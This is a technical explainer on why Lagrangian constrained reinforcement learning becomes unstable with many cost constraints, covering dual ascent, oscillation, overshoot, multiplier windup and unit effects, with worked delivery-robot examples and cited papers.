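# Training instability of Lagrangian reinforcement learning with many constraints

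## Constrained reinforcement learning with several costs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. It picks actions using a policy, which is now usually a neural network that turns a state into probabilities over actions. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected return, which is the average total reward per episode.

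Many tasks also come with limits. A delivery robot should deliver as many parcels as it can, but it should rarely hit anything, seldom exceed walking speed near people, and stay within its battery capacity. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps these limits separate from the reward. The Lagrangian method, a widely used way to train under such limits, gives each cost a penalty weight, called a multiplier, and learns the multipliers along with the policy. With several costs, the multipliers can oscillate, adjust too late or grow far apart in size, and a training run may end with some limits violated or the task unlearned.

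The obvious alternative is to set the penalties by hand, for example by deducting a fixed number of points for each collision and each watt-hour used. Ray, Achiam and Amodei objected in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that nobody can check before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Roy, Girgis and colleagues measured how much harder it becomes to find good weights as requirements are added. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, and many of the seven penalty weights they tried worked. When they added a second requirement, to keep off forbidden terrain 99% of the time, only two of the 49 combinations gave a policy that met both requirements and did the task well. When they added a third, on not running out of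 energy, none of the 343 combinations gave a policy that met all three and did the task well. The grid was coarse, so good weights may well lie between its points, but testing each combination would take a separate training run.

The standard formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next, a distribution of starting states, a reward r, and a discount factor γ below 1 that shrinks the weight of later steps. To these it adds m cost functions c_1, …, c_m and m limits d_1, …, d_m. For a policy π, the expected return and the expected total of cost i are

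J_R(π) = E[Σ_t γ^t r_t]  and  J_i(π) = E[Σ_t γ^t c_{i,t}],

and the problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_i(π) ≤ d_i for every i = 1, …, m.

The violation of constraint i is J_i − d_i when that is positive. The limits apply to averages, so a robot that crashes ten times in one episode and never in the next nine still meets a limit of one collision per episode (ignoring discounting).

The Lagrangian folds all of this into one expression, with a multiplier λ_i ≥ 0 for each cost:

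L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − Σ_i λ_i (J_i(π) − d_i).

Training adjusts the policy to increase L and the multipliers to decrease it. If the multipliers are fixed, the terms λ_i d_i are constants, so maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − Σ_i λ_i c_i. Any existing reinforcement learning algorithm can solve this problem, which explains much of the method's popularity.

### One iteration of PPO-Lagrangian

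The most common version builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method. Policy gradient methods use sampled episodes to estimate how the return changes with the network's parameters θ, then adjust θ to increase the return. To evaluate single actions, they use a critic, a second network that predicts how much reward is still to come from a given state. An action that does better than the critic's prediction has a positive advantage, and the update makes it more probable.

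An iteration of PPO-Lagrangian begins with a batch of episodes under the current policy. The average total of each cost over the batch is the estimate of J_i. The algorithm then fits the critics to the new data, one for the reward and one for each cost, and computes an advantage A_R for the reward and A_i for each cost. Next comes the policy step, which uses the weighted advantage

A = A_R − Σ_i λ_i A_i.

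PPO takes several gradient steps on the same batch, and it clips the objective so that the policy gains nothing from moving the probability of an action far from its old value. Finally each multiplier moves by dual ascent:

λ_i ← max(0, λ_i + η (J_i − d_i)),

where η is the dual learning rate. Violation raises a multiplier, room to spare lowers it, and the max clips it at zero, since a negative multiplier would pay the agent for incurring the cost.

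Suppose the robot earns one point per parcel and η is 0.01. One update might then look like this (the figures are invented):

| Cost per episode | Limit d_i | Measured J_i | λ_i before | λ_i after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 2 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Seconds above the speed limit | 10 | 4 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Energy, in watt-hours | 50 | 60 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

In the next policy step, a collision counts as much as 0.53 parcels and a watt-hour as much as 0.30. Speeding has zero weight until the robot breaks the limit on speeding again.

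Implementations differ in ways that affect stability. OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, updates its single multiplier before the policy and critics, so the policy step already reflects the latest costs. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) updates the multiplier last, so the policy responds one iteration later. OmniSafe also divides the weighted advantage by 1 + λ, which keeps a large multiplier λ from inflating the policy step. SafePO, another such library, updates the multiplier once per epoch with the Adam optimiser, according to its guide *Lagrangian Methods*. Adam rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients, so the update is not strictly proportional to the constraint violation.

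An example run in OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* lasts 10 million environment steps with 20,000 per epoch, so the multiplier is updated only 500 times. The guide lists overshoot and difficulty handling tasks with multiple costs among the method's known problems.

### Zero duality gap and the meaning of a multiplier

Whether the multipliers have a right value depends on duality. Let P⋆ be the best return that any policy can earn within the limits. For fixed multipliers λ ≥ 0, let D(λ) be the largest value of L over all policies. D(λ) is never below P⋆, because a policy that meets the limits loses nothing in the penalty terms. The lowest of these upper bounds is D⋆ = min D(λ) over λ ≥ 0, and the difference D⋆ − P⋆ is the duality gap. If the gap were positive, D(λ) would exceed P⋆ even with perfectly tuned multipliers.

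Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that D⋆ = P⋆ under three assumptions. The reward and costs must be bounded, the maximisation must range over all stochastic policies, and Slater's condition must hold. Slater's condition requires a single policy π̄ that satisfies every limit with some margin φ > 0, so that J_i(π̄) ≤ d_i − φ for all i. Having one policy that satisfies the collision limit and another that satisfies the energy limit is not enough. A robot that stands still usually satisfies the condition, unless one of the limits requires activity, such as visiting a minimum number of rooms.

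The theorem is not obvious, because return and cost are not concave functions of the policy. The proof therefore describes a policy by its occupation measure, the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair. Return and costs are linear in these shares. The attainable shares also form a convex set, meaning that for any two policies there is a third whose shares are a given mixture of theirs. The best return is therefore a concave function of the limits, and together with Slater's condition this implies that the duality gap is zero.

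A real network cannot represent every stochastic policy. Paternain and colleagues bound the resulting loss by

(B_0 + B Σ_i λ_i) ε / (1 − γ),

where ε measures how closely the network can imitate an arbitrary policy, B_0 and B bound the size of the reward and the costs, and the λ_i are the optimal multipliers of a slightly tightened problem. With γ = 0.99 the last factor multiplies the error by 100, and the bound loosens as the multipliers add up. They also concede that the usual networks, which output the mean and perhaps the variance of a distribution, are in general not universal approximators of policies.

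A zero gap gives the optimal multipliers λ_i⋆ a concrete meaning. Let P(d) be the best return under limits d. Whatever new limits d′ one chooses,

P(d′) ≤ P(d) + Σ_i λ_i⋆ (d_i′ − d_i).

Relaxing limit i by one unit therefore increases the return by at most λ_i⋆. If P has no kink at d, a small relaxation increases the return by almost exactly λ_i⋆ per unit. For example, if the robot's correct energy multiplier is 0.3, allowing one more watt-hour increases the return by about 0.3 parcels. The multiplier is measured in parcels per watt-hour, so recording energy in joules would change its value.

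Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimated this exchange rate by experiment. On eight benchmark tasks, each with a single cost limit, they trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 and plotted return against cost. The slopes differed widely between tasks. In a task where a simple robot drives to a goal, the multipliers they chose for limits of 10 and 25 gave returns of 5.80 and 23.80, or about one point of return per unit of cost incurred. In a circling task, the same change in limit raised the return from 43.42 to 45.16, which is within the spread between runs. The right multiplier depends on the task and on where the limit falls on that task's return-cost curve, and the algorithm has no information about either in advance.

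Complementary slackness also follows from the zero gap. Since P⋆ = D⋆, the penalty terms must vanish at the optimum, and as none of them can have the wrong sign there, each must vanish separately:

λ_i⋆ (J_i(π⋆) − d_i) = 0 for every i.

So a constraint with room to spare has multiplier zero. If the best policy speeds for four seconds when the limit is ten, the speeding limit doesn't reduce the number of parcels delivered, and its correct weight is zero. A cost exactly at its limit can also have multiplier zero, if the best policy would have the same cost without the limit.

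Slater's condition has a second use, which bears directly on the number of constraints. Evaluating L at the policy π̄ gives

Σ_i λ_i⋆ ≤ (P⋆ − J_R(π̄)) / φ,

so the optimal multipliers cannot be arbitrarily large. A lemma in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) gives the bound as 1/φ, which is what this expression comes to when returns differ by at most 1. Adding a constraint can never widen the margin φ that one policy achieves on all limits at once, and a constraint that pulls against the others will narrow it. If the best policy delivers 30 parcels and π̄ none, a margin of 0.5 caps the sum of the multipliers at 60, and a margin of 0.05 caps it at 600. The actual multipliers may stay far below the cap. Equality constraints leave no margin at all, and *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General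 Utilities* (2023) accordingly treats their absence as the usual case in which the condition holds.

### What the theorem leaves open

These results describe the solution, and don't guarantee that dual ascent approaches it smoothly or that the final policy is a good one. Paternain and colleagues prove convergence only for the dual value D(λ), to within an error that includes one term per constraint, and their algorithm almost fully maximises L before every multiplier update. PPO-Lagrangian, by contrast, takes only a few policy steps between multiplier updates. Proofs for algorithms that update both together have needed the multipliers to move more slowly than the policy. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) pointed out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that slow multiplier updates allow many policies that break the limits before the penalties take full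 effect.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a two-constraint example in which the duality gap is zero but the policy never settles. An agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It should spend at least a third of its time in each region (as a cost constraint, at most two thirds of its time outside each) and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. The agent can solve the problem by choosing between its two options with equal probability at every step.

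For fixed multipliers that are both below 1, the best policy returns to the base at every chance and spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the two regions. If the larger multiplier exceeds 1, the best policy stays permanently in that region, which leaves too little time for the other. The coin-tossing policy maximises L only when both multipliers equal exactly 1, and then so does every other policy, because every place contributes equally to L. Dual ascent therefore pushes the multipliers up and down around 1 while the policy jumps between extremes. The time shares are correct over the whole run, but no single policy along the way achieves them.

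Gradual policy updates also cause a delay. In one run of 400,000 short episodes, the first region's multiplier passed 1 near episode 382,000, but the policy switched only near episode 390,000. By then the multiplier had grown larger than necessary.

The example uses long-run averages instead of discounted totals. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that the policies do approach the optimum if only one policy maximises L at the optimal multipliers. But an unconstrained problem always has a deterministic best policy, whereas a constrained one often needs a randomised policy, and whenever it does, more than one policy must maximise L at those multipliers. They expect such ties to be widespread. This is awkward in practice because engineers normally keep the last policy of a run and have no use for the average of its history.

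### What counts as instability

Instability here means any of three faults in a training run. Oscillation is the repeated swing of costs and multipliers around their final values. Overshoot is a cost passing its limit because the multiplier responds late. Multiplier imbalance is a spread among the multipliers that comes from units, timing or duplicated constraints. A spread is a fault only when it no longer reflects how hard each constraint binds, since complementary slackness requires some multipliers to be zero while others are large.

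Sampling noise can look like oscillation on a training curve because each J_i is an average over a finite batch, so it varies even when the policy does not change. With the policy and multipliers frozen, averaging over four times as many independent episodes halves the standard deviation of this noise. A real oscillation remains with more data because the policy's true expected cost is changing.

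If no policy can meet all the limits at once, at least one cost stays above its limit whatever the agent does. Under dual ascent, the multipliers then grow without bound until the reward has almost no effect on training, and no update rule can fix this. The logs alone may not be enough to tell this problem from a multiplier that is merely slow to adjust. It can help to train a policy in a separate run without the reward, only to reduce the largest violation. If that policy meets every limit, the limits are compatible and the problem lies in the original training. If it fails, the limits may still be compatible, because the search may have missed a policy that meets them.

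## Oscillation and overshoot in coupled multiplier updates

Dual ascent can overshoot even when the limits are compatible and every cost measurement is exact, because a multiplier rises only while its cost exceeds the limit. A multiplier that starts at zero therefore cannot become positive without some violation.

The rule also determines how much violation this takes. Adding up the updates over a run, and bearing in mind that the clipping at zero can only push λ_i up, gives

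Σ (J_i − d_i) ≤ (final λ_i − initial λ_i) / η,

with equality if the clipping never acts. Suppose the delivery robot's correct energy multiplier is 0.3 and η is 0.01. Starting from zero, the excess energy at successive updates, less any later savings, has to add up to 30 watt-hours. That could be ten watt-hours too many at each of three updates, or one too many at each of thirty. A larger η shrinks the total, but it also makes the multiplier swing more.

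### Why the multiplier lags behind the cost

The swings are easier to see if we treat training time as continuous. Let a dot denote the rate of change over training, and let α be the speed of the multiplier relative to the policy. Dual ascent then becomes λ̇ = α(J − d), which makes λ the running integral of the violation. Control engineers call this integral control, and Stooke and colleagues based their analysis on this comparison.

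The multiplier integrates the constraint violation, so it lags behind the cost. It keeps rising until the cost returns to the limit. The penalty is therefore strongest just as the cost reaches the limit, and it drives the cost well below it. The multiplier then falls for too long, and the cost climbs back above the limit. If the cost follows a sine wave, the multiplier follows a quarter of a cycle behind. Stooke and colleagues show this 90-degree offset in a run on DoggoButton1, a simulated task in which a four-legged robot presses buttons under a cost limit of 200. The cost and multiplier oscillated throughout training.

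Platt and Barr worked out the motion in 1988, for a general problem of minimising f(θ) subject to g(θ) = 0. Here f is −J_R, g is J − d for a single cost, and θ stands for the policy's parameters. The derivation, as Stooke and colleagues restate it, starts from gradient steps on both variables:

θ̇ = −∇f − λ∇g  and  λ̇ = αg.

Differentiating the equation for θ̇ once more gives θ̈ = −(∇²f + λ∇²g)θ̇ − λ̇∇g. Substituting αg for λ̇ then leaves

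θ̈ + Aθ̇ + αg∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

This equation has the same form as the one for a weight on a spring with friction. The term αg∇g is the spring, which pulls the policy back towards the limit with a force that grows with the violation. The matrix A is the friction, which comes entirely from the curvature of the objective and the cost with respect to the parameters. Raising α stiffens the spring without adding friction. Platt and Barr showed that if A is positive definite, meaning there is friction in every direction, the system converges to a solution that meets the constraint. They also noted that it tends to oscillate on the way, with a frequency and settling time that depend on α.

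The derivation assumes an equality constraint. An inequality constraint J ≤ d behaves the same way as long as its multiplier stays above zero.

### A linear model with m constraints

Stooke and colleagues work out the case of one constraint and leave multiple constraints to standard techniques. The calculations below use a linear model, which is enough to show how several constraints interact. They are illustrations, not measurements from training runs.

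Let the return be a bowl turned upside down, J_R = −(a/2)|x − x_R|², where x describes the policy, x_R is the policy that the reward alone would favour, and a is the reward's curvature. Let each cost be linear, J_i − d_i = g_i·x, and stack the gradients g_i as the rows of a matrix G. Then

ẋ = −a(x − x_R) − Gᵀλ  and  λ̇ = αGx,

and the same two steps as before give

ẍ + aẋ + αGᵀGx = 0.

The singular value decomposition of G splits this motion into independent modes. Each mode is a direction in policy space paired with a combination of multipliers, and its singular value σ measures how strongly the two act on each other. A mode evolves as e^{st}, where s solves

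s² + as + ασ² = 0.

If ασ² is at most a²/4, the mode settles without oscillating. Above that threshold it oscillates, and the peak of each half-cycle is exp(−πa/√(4ασ² − a²)) times as large as the one before.

The squared singular values are the eigenvalues of GGᵀ, the matrix of inner products between the cost gradients. If every gradient has length one, these eigenvalues sum to m. When the gradients are all orthogonal, each σ² is 1 and adding another orthogonal constraint does not change the existing modes. When all m gradients coincide, one mode has σ² = m and the others have σ² = 0. In this model, adding constraints is therefore harmful only to the extent that their gradients overlap.

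In this example, a = α = 1, the policy starts at the limit with all multipliers at zero, and the policy that maximizes the reward is one unit past the limit.

| | One constraint | Ten identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| Peak violation | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Size of each half-swing relative to the last | 16% | 60% |
| Duration of a full swing | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| Violation minus slack, summed over time | 1.0 | 0.10 |
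| Violation alone, summed over time | 1.2 | 0.25 |

Ten copies of a constraint have ten multipliers that rise together, which affects the policy in the same way as one multiplier with ten times the dual learning rate. The response is faster and the peak violation is less than half as high, so judged by violation alone, duplication helps here. Damping is unchanged. The swings halve in size every 1.4 units of time in both columns, but they are more than three times as frequent with ten copies.

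That changes once training proceeds in steps. Let the policy move with step size h and the multipliers with dual learning rate η, so that α = η/h. If both updates use the old values of the other variable, each step multiplies the squared size of a swing by

1 − h(a − ησ²).

The discrete step thus cancels part of the damping, and more of it for larger σ. With m identical copies of a constraint, the oscillation grows once ηm exceeds a. At η = 0.05 and a = 1, the limit is 20 copies. With 21, the oscillation grows until clipping at zero or curvature that the model omits stops the growth.

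The order of the updates makes a large difference. If the multipliers move first and the policy step uses their new values, the factor becomes 1 − ha, which does not depend on m. A different instability still appears when hηm exceeds 4 − 2ha, but with h also at 0.05 that takes 1,560 copies. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) recommend this alternating order in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*. They cite earlier theory in which alternating updates stay bounded on a class of two-player problems where simultaneous ones diverge, and they add that the change requires no extra evaluations of the objective or the constraints. OmniSafe uses the alternating order, updating the multiplier before the policy. An implementation that updates the multipliers last, from the same batch, effectively makes simultaneous updates.

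### Partly overlapping constraints

Now suppose two constraints are similar but not exact copies, with unit gradients that have a cosine of 0.9 between them, as might happen with a limit on collisions and a limit on near misses. The eigenvalues of GGᵀ are then 1.9 for the sum of the two multipliers and 0.1 for their difference.

With a = α = 1, the sum oscillates, and each half-swing is 29% the size of the one before. The oscillation decays with a time constant of 2 (the time it takes to shrink to 37% of its size). The difference approaches its final value more slowly, without oscillating, with a time constant of about 9. The total penalty can therefore look settled while the split between the two constraints is still wrong, with one cost above its limit and the other below.

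If the cosine is −0.9, the constraints conflict. The multipliers then oscillate in opposite directions instead of together, and their average changes slowly.

Lowering the dual learning rate stops the strong modes from oscillating but makes the slow modes slower. To stop the mode with σ² = 1.9 from oscillating, α must fall to 0.13, which raises the time constant of the other mode from 9 to 75. Since the σ² values sum to m, overlap always creates weak modes along with strong ones, and no single dual learning rate suits both. Costs recorded in different units spread the singular values further.

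Sohrabi and colleagues found similar trouble outside reinforcement learning. They trained a hard-margin support vector machine, a classifier that seeks the widest gap between two classes, with one constraint per training example. They tuned each update rule to bring the multipliers as close as possible to their known optimum after 5,000 steps. The popular optimisers they tried still oscillated and did not converge, and only a rule with an added proportional term, as in PID control, reached the optimum. All the classifiers separated the training data perfectly, so the errors in the multipliers could not be detected from training accuracy. They conclude that momentum and Adam do not reliably fix the problem, which matters for libraries such as SafePO that run Adam on the multiplier.

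### What deep reinforcement learning adds

A neural network policy departs from the linear model in ways that mostly reduce the friction.

The model's most basic simplification is that it assumes the same curvature a > 0 everywhere. The return of a neural network policy is not a concave function of its parameters, so A can be close to zero or negative in some directions, and Platt and Barr's condition then fails. A also includes the term λ∇²g, so a large multiplier increases damping where the cost curves upwards and reduces it where the cost curves downwards.

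Sampling noise also changes the true cost, because an error in the measured cost moves the multiplier, which moves the policy. If all m copies of a constraint use the same noisy batch, the true cost in the linear model keeps fluctuating, with a variance that settles at a level proportional to αm/a. Ten copies give ten times the variance of one copy and about three times the standard deviation.

Cost estimates can also be late, for example when an implementation averages costs over past episodes or learns from stored data. This delay adds to the multiplier's existing quarter-cycle lag. With one constraint and a = α = 1, the swings stop shrinking once the delay reaches 1.15 units of time, but with ten copies of the constraint, a delay of 0.10 is enough.

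The optimal multiplier also changes during training. Stooke and colleagues point out that the reward's pressure on the costs can change as the agent learns. A robot that has just discovered a faster route has more to gain from speeding than before, so it needs a different multiplier. Stooke and colleagues add that the multiplier can drift away from the optimum even if it starts there, because each iteration only partly optimises the policy.

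Dual restarts are a possible fix that resets a multiplier to zero as soon as its constraint is satisfied with some margin. Sohrabi and colleagues warn that this method depends on knowing exactly whether the constraint holds. A constraint at its limit will look satisfied in roughly half of all noisy batches, and each time the reset discards a multiplier that the policy still needs.

### The average policy and the last policy

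The damping can vanish even in very small problems. Return and costs are linear in the occupancy measure, so the objective has no curvature in those coordinates. With a = 0, the linear model oscillates forever at constant amplitude.

Oscillation can occur even in a bandit problem, where the agent makes a single choice and there are no states. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a bandit with two actions in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*. One action earns a reward of 1, and the other earns 1 towards a requirement that must average at least 0.7. The best policy picks the rewarded action 30% of the time. A standard primal-dual method kept oscillating around this mixture over 1,000 iterations.

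Yet such methods come with convergence proofs, and the proofs are correct. They concern the average over the run. The inequality at the start of this section already contains half of the argument: dividing it by the number of iterations T gives

average violation of constraint i ≤ (final λ_i − initial λ_i) / (ηT).

As long as the multiplier stays bounded, the average violation goes to zero, even if the individual policies oscillate widely. This holds for each constraint separately, so the argument still applies when constraints are added, though they may raise the bound on the multipliers.

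Such a guarantee applies directly to the mixture policy, which draws one of the T stored policies at random and follows it. Lu and colleagues object that this takes a lot of memory and that the constraints hold only on average over the draw. Any single policy drawn may violate them badly. With a small table of states, one can instead average the occupancy measures and recover a single policy from the result, but averaging neural network parameters does not have the same effect.

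Averaging remains common in current theory. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) form each episode's policy by mixing the results of many primal-dual iterations. They prove that, for tasks with finitely many states and actions, learning under one constraint needs essentially no more episodes than learning without constraints, provided small violations are acceptable. They leave multiple constraints to future research.

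The choice of average also affects how one counts violations during training. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, distinguish soft violation, where episodes below the limit offset those above it, from hard violation, where only the excesses count. A run that alternates between one unit over the limit and one unit under it has a soft violation near zero and a hard violation that grows with every second episode. In the linear example, hard violation is 1.2 times soft violation with one constraint and 2.5 times with ten copies of it.

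Zhou and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee on return for their method that controls hard violation than for their method that controls soft violation. Over K episodes, the bound on return lost relative to the best policy grows in proportion to √K for the soft-violation method, up to logarithmic factors, and in proportion to K^{3/4} for the hard-violation method. At 10,000 episodes, these factors are 100 and 1,000. Neither method guarantees that any particular episode stays within the limit.

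### How the last policy can be made to converge

A last-iterate guarantee applies to the final policy that training produces. In the linear model, a method needs damping that does not depend on the curvature of the reward to have such a guarantee.

Optimistic updates add damping by extrapolating the gradient. Each variable follows twice its current gradient minus the previous one, which estimates the next gradient. For small steps, this changes the damping from a − ησ² under simultaneous updates to roughly a + ησ², so modes with larger σ gain more damping. With 20 copies of the constraint and both step sizes at 0.05, oscillations neither grow nor shrink under simultaneous updates, but optimistic updates reduce them by about 5% per step. ReLOAD (Moskovitz et al., 2023) applies this idea to CMDPs. According to the comparison by Lu and colleagues, its guarantee covers several constraints but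 specifies no rate.

The augmented Lagrangian method adds a penalty of strength c on the squared violation. Stooke and colleagues show that this penalty adds c∇g∇gᵀ to the friction matrix, plus a term in the cost's curvature that may have the wrong sign. In the linear model with equality constraints, each mode gains friction cσ². *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026), an earlier paper from Lu's group, uses the method to obtain a last-iterate convergence result for several constraints, but it must solve an inner problem accurately between multiplier updates.

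Regularisation changes the problem itself. An entropy bonus of strength τ rewards the policy for choosing its actions at random. For any fixed multipliers there is then only one best policy, and it shifts smoothly as the multipliers change, so the policy no longer jumps between extremes that tie. Dual regularisation of strength μ makes each multiplier leak:

λ_i ← max(0, (1 − ημ)λ_i + η(J_i − d_i)).

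In the linear model the leak adds αμ to the friction of every mode. It also shifts the resting point. A multiplier that leaks can hold its value only if violations keep refilling it, so where the updates come to rest,

violation of constraint i = μλ_i.

With μ = 0.01 and a multiplier of 1, the cost ends up 0.01 above its limit. The larger a constraint's multiplier, the further its cost ends up above the limit.

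Lu and colleagues combine the two kinds of regularisation. Each iteration of their algorithm takes one natural policy gradient step, which measures the size of a policy change by how far the action probabilities move, and then one leaky multiplier update. After the last iteration, the algorithm fixes the multipliers and optimises the policy for a few more steps, so the guarantee depends on the last multipliers. They prove that the resulting policy is within order ε of the best return, and violates each limit by at most order ε, after about 1/ε⁵ policy gradient evaluations. If the starting policy is already nearly optimal for the initial multipliers, 1/ε^3.5 evaluations are enough. Taking more policy steps per multiplier update lowers this exponent by letting the policy catch up before the multipliers move again. With K steps the exponent is 2 + 3/2^K, which gives 2.75 for two steps and approaches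 2 for many.

The assumptions are milder than in most earlier results, many of which required training to start from every state with positive probability, but they are still far from the conditions of deep reinforcement learning. The main theorems require Slater's condition, a finite table of states and actions, and exact values for each policy. The algorithm also caps each multiplier at a level that depends on the Slater margin, which an engineer would seldom know. An extension replaces the table with policies built on fixed features, provided the features can represent the value functions to within an error of order ε⁴.

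The headline rates leave out the number of constraints, which enters through the dual step size. Lu and colleagues show that the violations, as functions of the multipliers, can change at a rate of up to m/(τ(1 − γ)³), and the dual learning rate must therefore stay below about

τ(1 − γ)³ / m.

The same 1/m appears in the linear model, where η had to stay below a/m, with the entropy bonus here replacing the reward's curvature. Both describe the worst case, in which all the constraints push the same way. Tracking the factors of m through the proof of the 1/ε⁵ result suggests that the number of iterations grows roughly as m^3.5, so ten constraints would need about 3,000 times as many iterations as one. The proof combines many loose inequalities, so the true growth is probably much slower.

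The paper's experiments indicate how loose the bounds are. On a small grid task with γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.0001, the bounds permit a dual learning rate of 10⁻⁷ for a single constraint. The smallest rate tried was 0.0001, a thousand times larger, and the method still converged without oscillating. It also converged without oscillating on the bandit, where μ = 0.01 implies a final shortfall of about 0.01. But all these experiments had one constraint and at most 25 states, so they do not test the method with more constraints.

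## How multipliers become unbalanced

The linear model mostly used cost gradients of equal length. Real costs come in different units, take different amounts of training to bring under control, and sometimes duplicate each other. All of this affects how fast each multiplier grows and how strongly it influences the policy.

Unequal multipliers are a fault only when their differences do not reflect how hard each constraint binds. The raw values are a poor guide to this because their units differ. The product λ_i⋆ d_i is easier to compare because it is in parcels for every constraint and does not depend on the unit of the cost. For example, if the delivery robot's correct multipliers are 0.3 for energy, with a limit of 50 watt-hours, and 0.5 for collisions, with a limit of 2, the products are 15 and 1. Energy therefore binds much harder even though its multiplier is smaller. Relaxing the energy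 limit by 1% gains about 0.15 parcels, while relaxing the collision limit by 1% gains about 0.01.

### Units

Suppose an engineer switches to a smaller unit, so that a cost and its limit both become s times larger. Each dual update then changes the multiplier by s times as much, and the gradient of the cost is also s times larger. The constraint contributes its multiplier times its cost gradient to the policy gradient, so this contribution grows s² times as fast, as if the dual learning rate for that one constraint had been multiplied by s².

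Meanwhile, the correct multiplier becomes s times smaller, because the constraint value it multiplies is s times larger in the smaller units. The multiplier therefore grows faster towards a lower target. Changing the units changes the path of a training run, even though the solution of the problem stays the same.

Suppose a robot has 50 collisions against a limit of 25 and uses 0.20 kilowatt-hours against a limit of 0.10, so both costs are 100% over. With a dual learning rate of 0.01, one update adds 0.25 to the collision multiplier and 0.001 to the energy multiplier, a ratio of 250. If both costs respond equally to the policy in percentage terms, the collision gradient is also 250 times larger. The pressure on the policy from each constraint is its multiplier times its gradient, so the two pressures differ by a factor of 250² = 62,500. At this rate, the energy pressure would take 62,500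 updates to reach the level that the collision pressure reaches in one, and OmniSafe's example run has only 500 updates.

Some common implementation choices remove one of the two factors. Adam rescales the multipliers' steps, so both multipliers grow at similar speeds, but the gradients still differ by a factor of 250. Standardising each cost's advantages to unit variance evens out the gradients, but the multipliers still grow at different speeds.

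*Physics-Informed Graph-Based Safe RL with Constraint-Specific Critics for Community Battery Coordination* (Huang, Yang and Wang, 2026) uses standardised advantages with one dual learning rate for three costs. Its agent controls neighbourhood batteries on a simulated power grid. One cost adds up how far voltages stray outside the permitted band, another counts the places where they do so, and the third measures overloaded lines. In tests of the best agent, the count was about 15 times as large as the total deviation. If the limits are in the same proportion, the same percentage violation raises the count's multiplier about 15 times as fast as the deviation's.

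Standardising the advantages also makes the multiplier compare one standard deviation of cost advantage with one of reward advantage, as *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) explains. The right multiplier therefore shifts whenever the spread of the advantages changes, even if the trade-off between return and cost stays the same.

### Slow constraints and windup

Two constraints in the same units can still end up with very different multipliers if the agent learns to satisfy one much later than the other. Roy and colleagues warn that when a behaviour takes a long time to discover, its multiplier can become very large, causing very large policy updates that destabilise learning.

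Suppose a robot must learn to return to its charger, and its battery may run flat in at most one episode out of ten. For the first 300 updates it runs flat in nine out of ten. The violation is 0.8, so with a dual learning rate of 0.01 the multiplier rises from zero to 2.4. Suppose the correct value is 0.4. Even if the robot then learns to recharge perfectly, the rate of flat batteries is only 0.1 below its limit, so each update lowers the multiplier by 0.001. It takes 2,000 updates to return to 0.4.

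A constraint's cost often cannot be negative, so it can fall below its limit d_i by at most d_i but can exceed it by much more. Multipliers for strict limits are therefore especially prone to windup, and when the limit is zero, the multiplier cannot come down at all.

While the multiplier is too large, the other terms have less influence. If an implementation divides the weighted advantage by one plus the sum of the multipliers, the reward's share is 29% at a multiplier of 2.4, compared with 71% at 0.4 (ignoring the other constraints). The other costs lose influence in the same proportion, so they may rise above their limits, and their multipliers then start to wind up as well.

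### Redundant constraints

If two constraints are duplicates, there may be no single correct value for each multiplier. Suppose the robot has two collision counters with the same limit, and one counter on its own would need a multiplier of 0.6. With both in use, any two non-negative multipliers that add up to 0.6, such as 0.6 and 0 or 0.3 and 0.3, penalize the policy equally.

More generally, at a smooth optimum the pull of the reward balances the pressure of the constraints:

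∇J_R = Σ_i λ_i ∇J_i.

The constraint gradients ∇J_i are linearly dependent if some weights μ_i, not all zero, give Σ_i μ_i ∇J_i = 0. Adding any multiple of these weights to the multipliers leaves the multiplier-weighted sum of the gradients unchanged. If every constraint with a nonzero weight is at its limit and no multiplier becomes negative, the new multipliers are as good as the old ones.

If the two counters give identical readings, dual ascent changes both multipliers by the same amount, so their difference stays constant unless clipping changes it. If the counters make independent errors, the difference drifts at random, and nothing corrects it because the policy responds only to the sum. When each counter's error has a standard deviation of one collision and the dual learning rate is 0.01, the difference typically reaches about 0.32 after 500 updates, more than half of the total weight.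 One multiplier may eventually reach zero, leaving all the weight on the other. On a training plot, it would look as if one of the two limits no longer mattered.

The drift does not directly harm the policy, but it makes the multipliers misleading as estimates of how much relaxing each limit would gain. The inequality for P(d′) in the first section holds for every valid pair of multipliers. With the pair 0 and 0.6, it implies that relaxing only the first limit gains nothing, because the old limit still applies to the second counter. The pair 0.6 and 0 implies the same for relaxing only the second limit. An engineer who sees a multiplier of 0.3 on each counter and relaxes one limit would expect to gain 0.3 parcels for each extra collision allowed, but would gain nothing.

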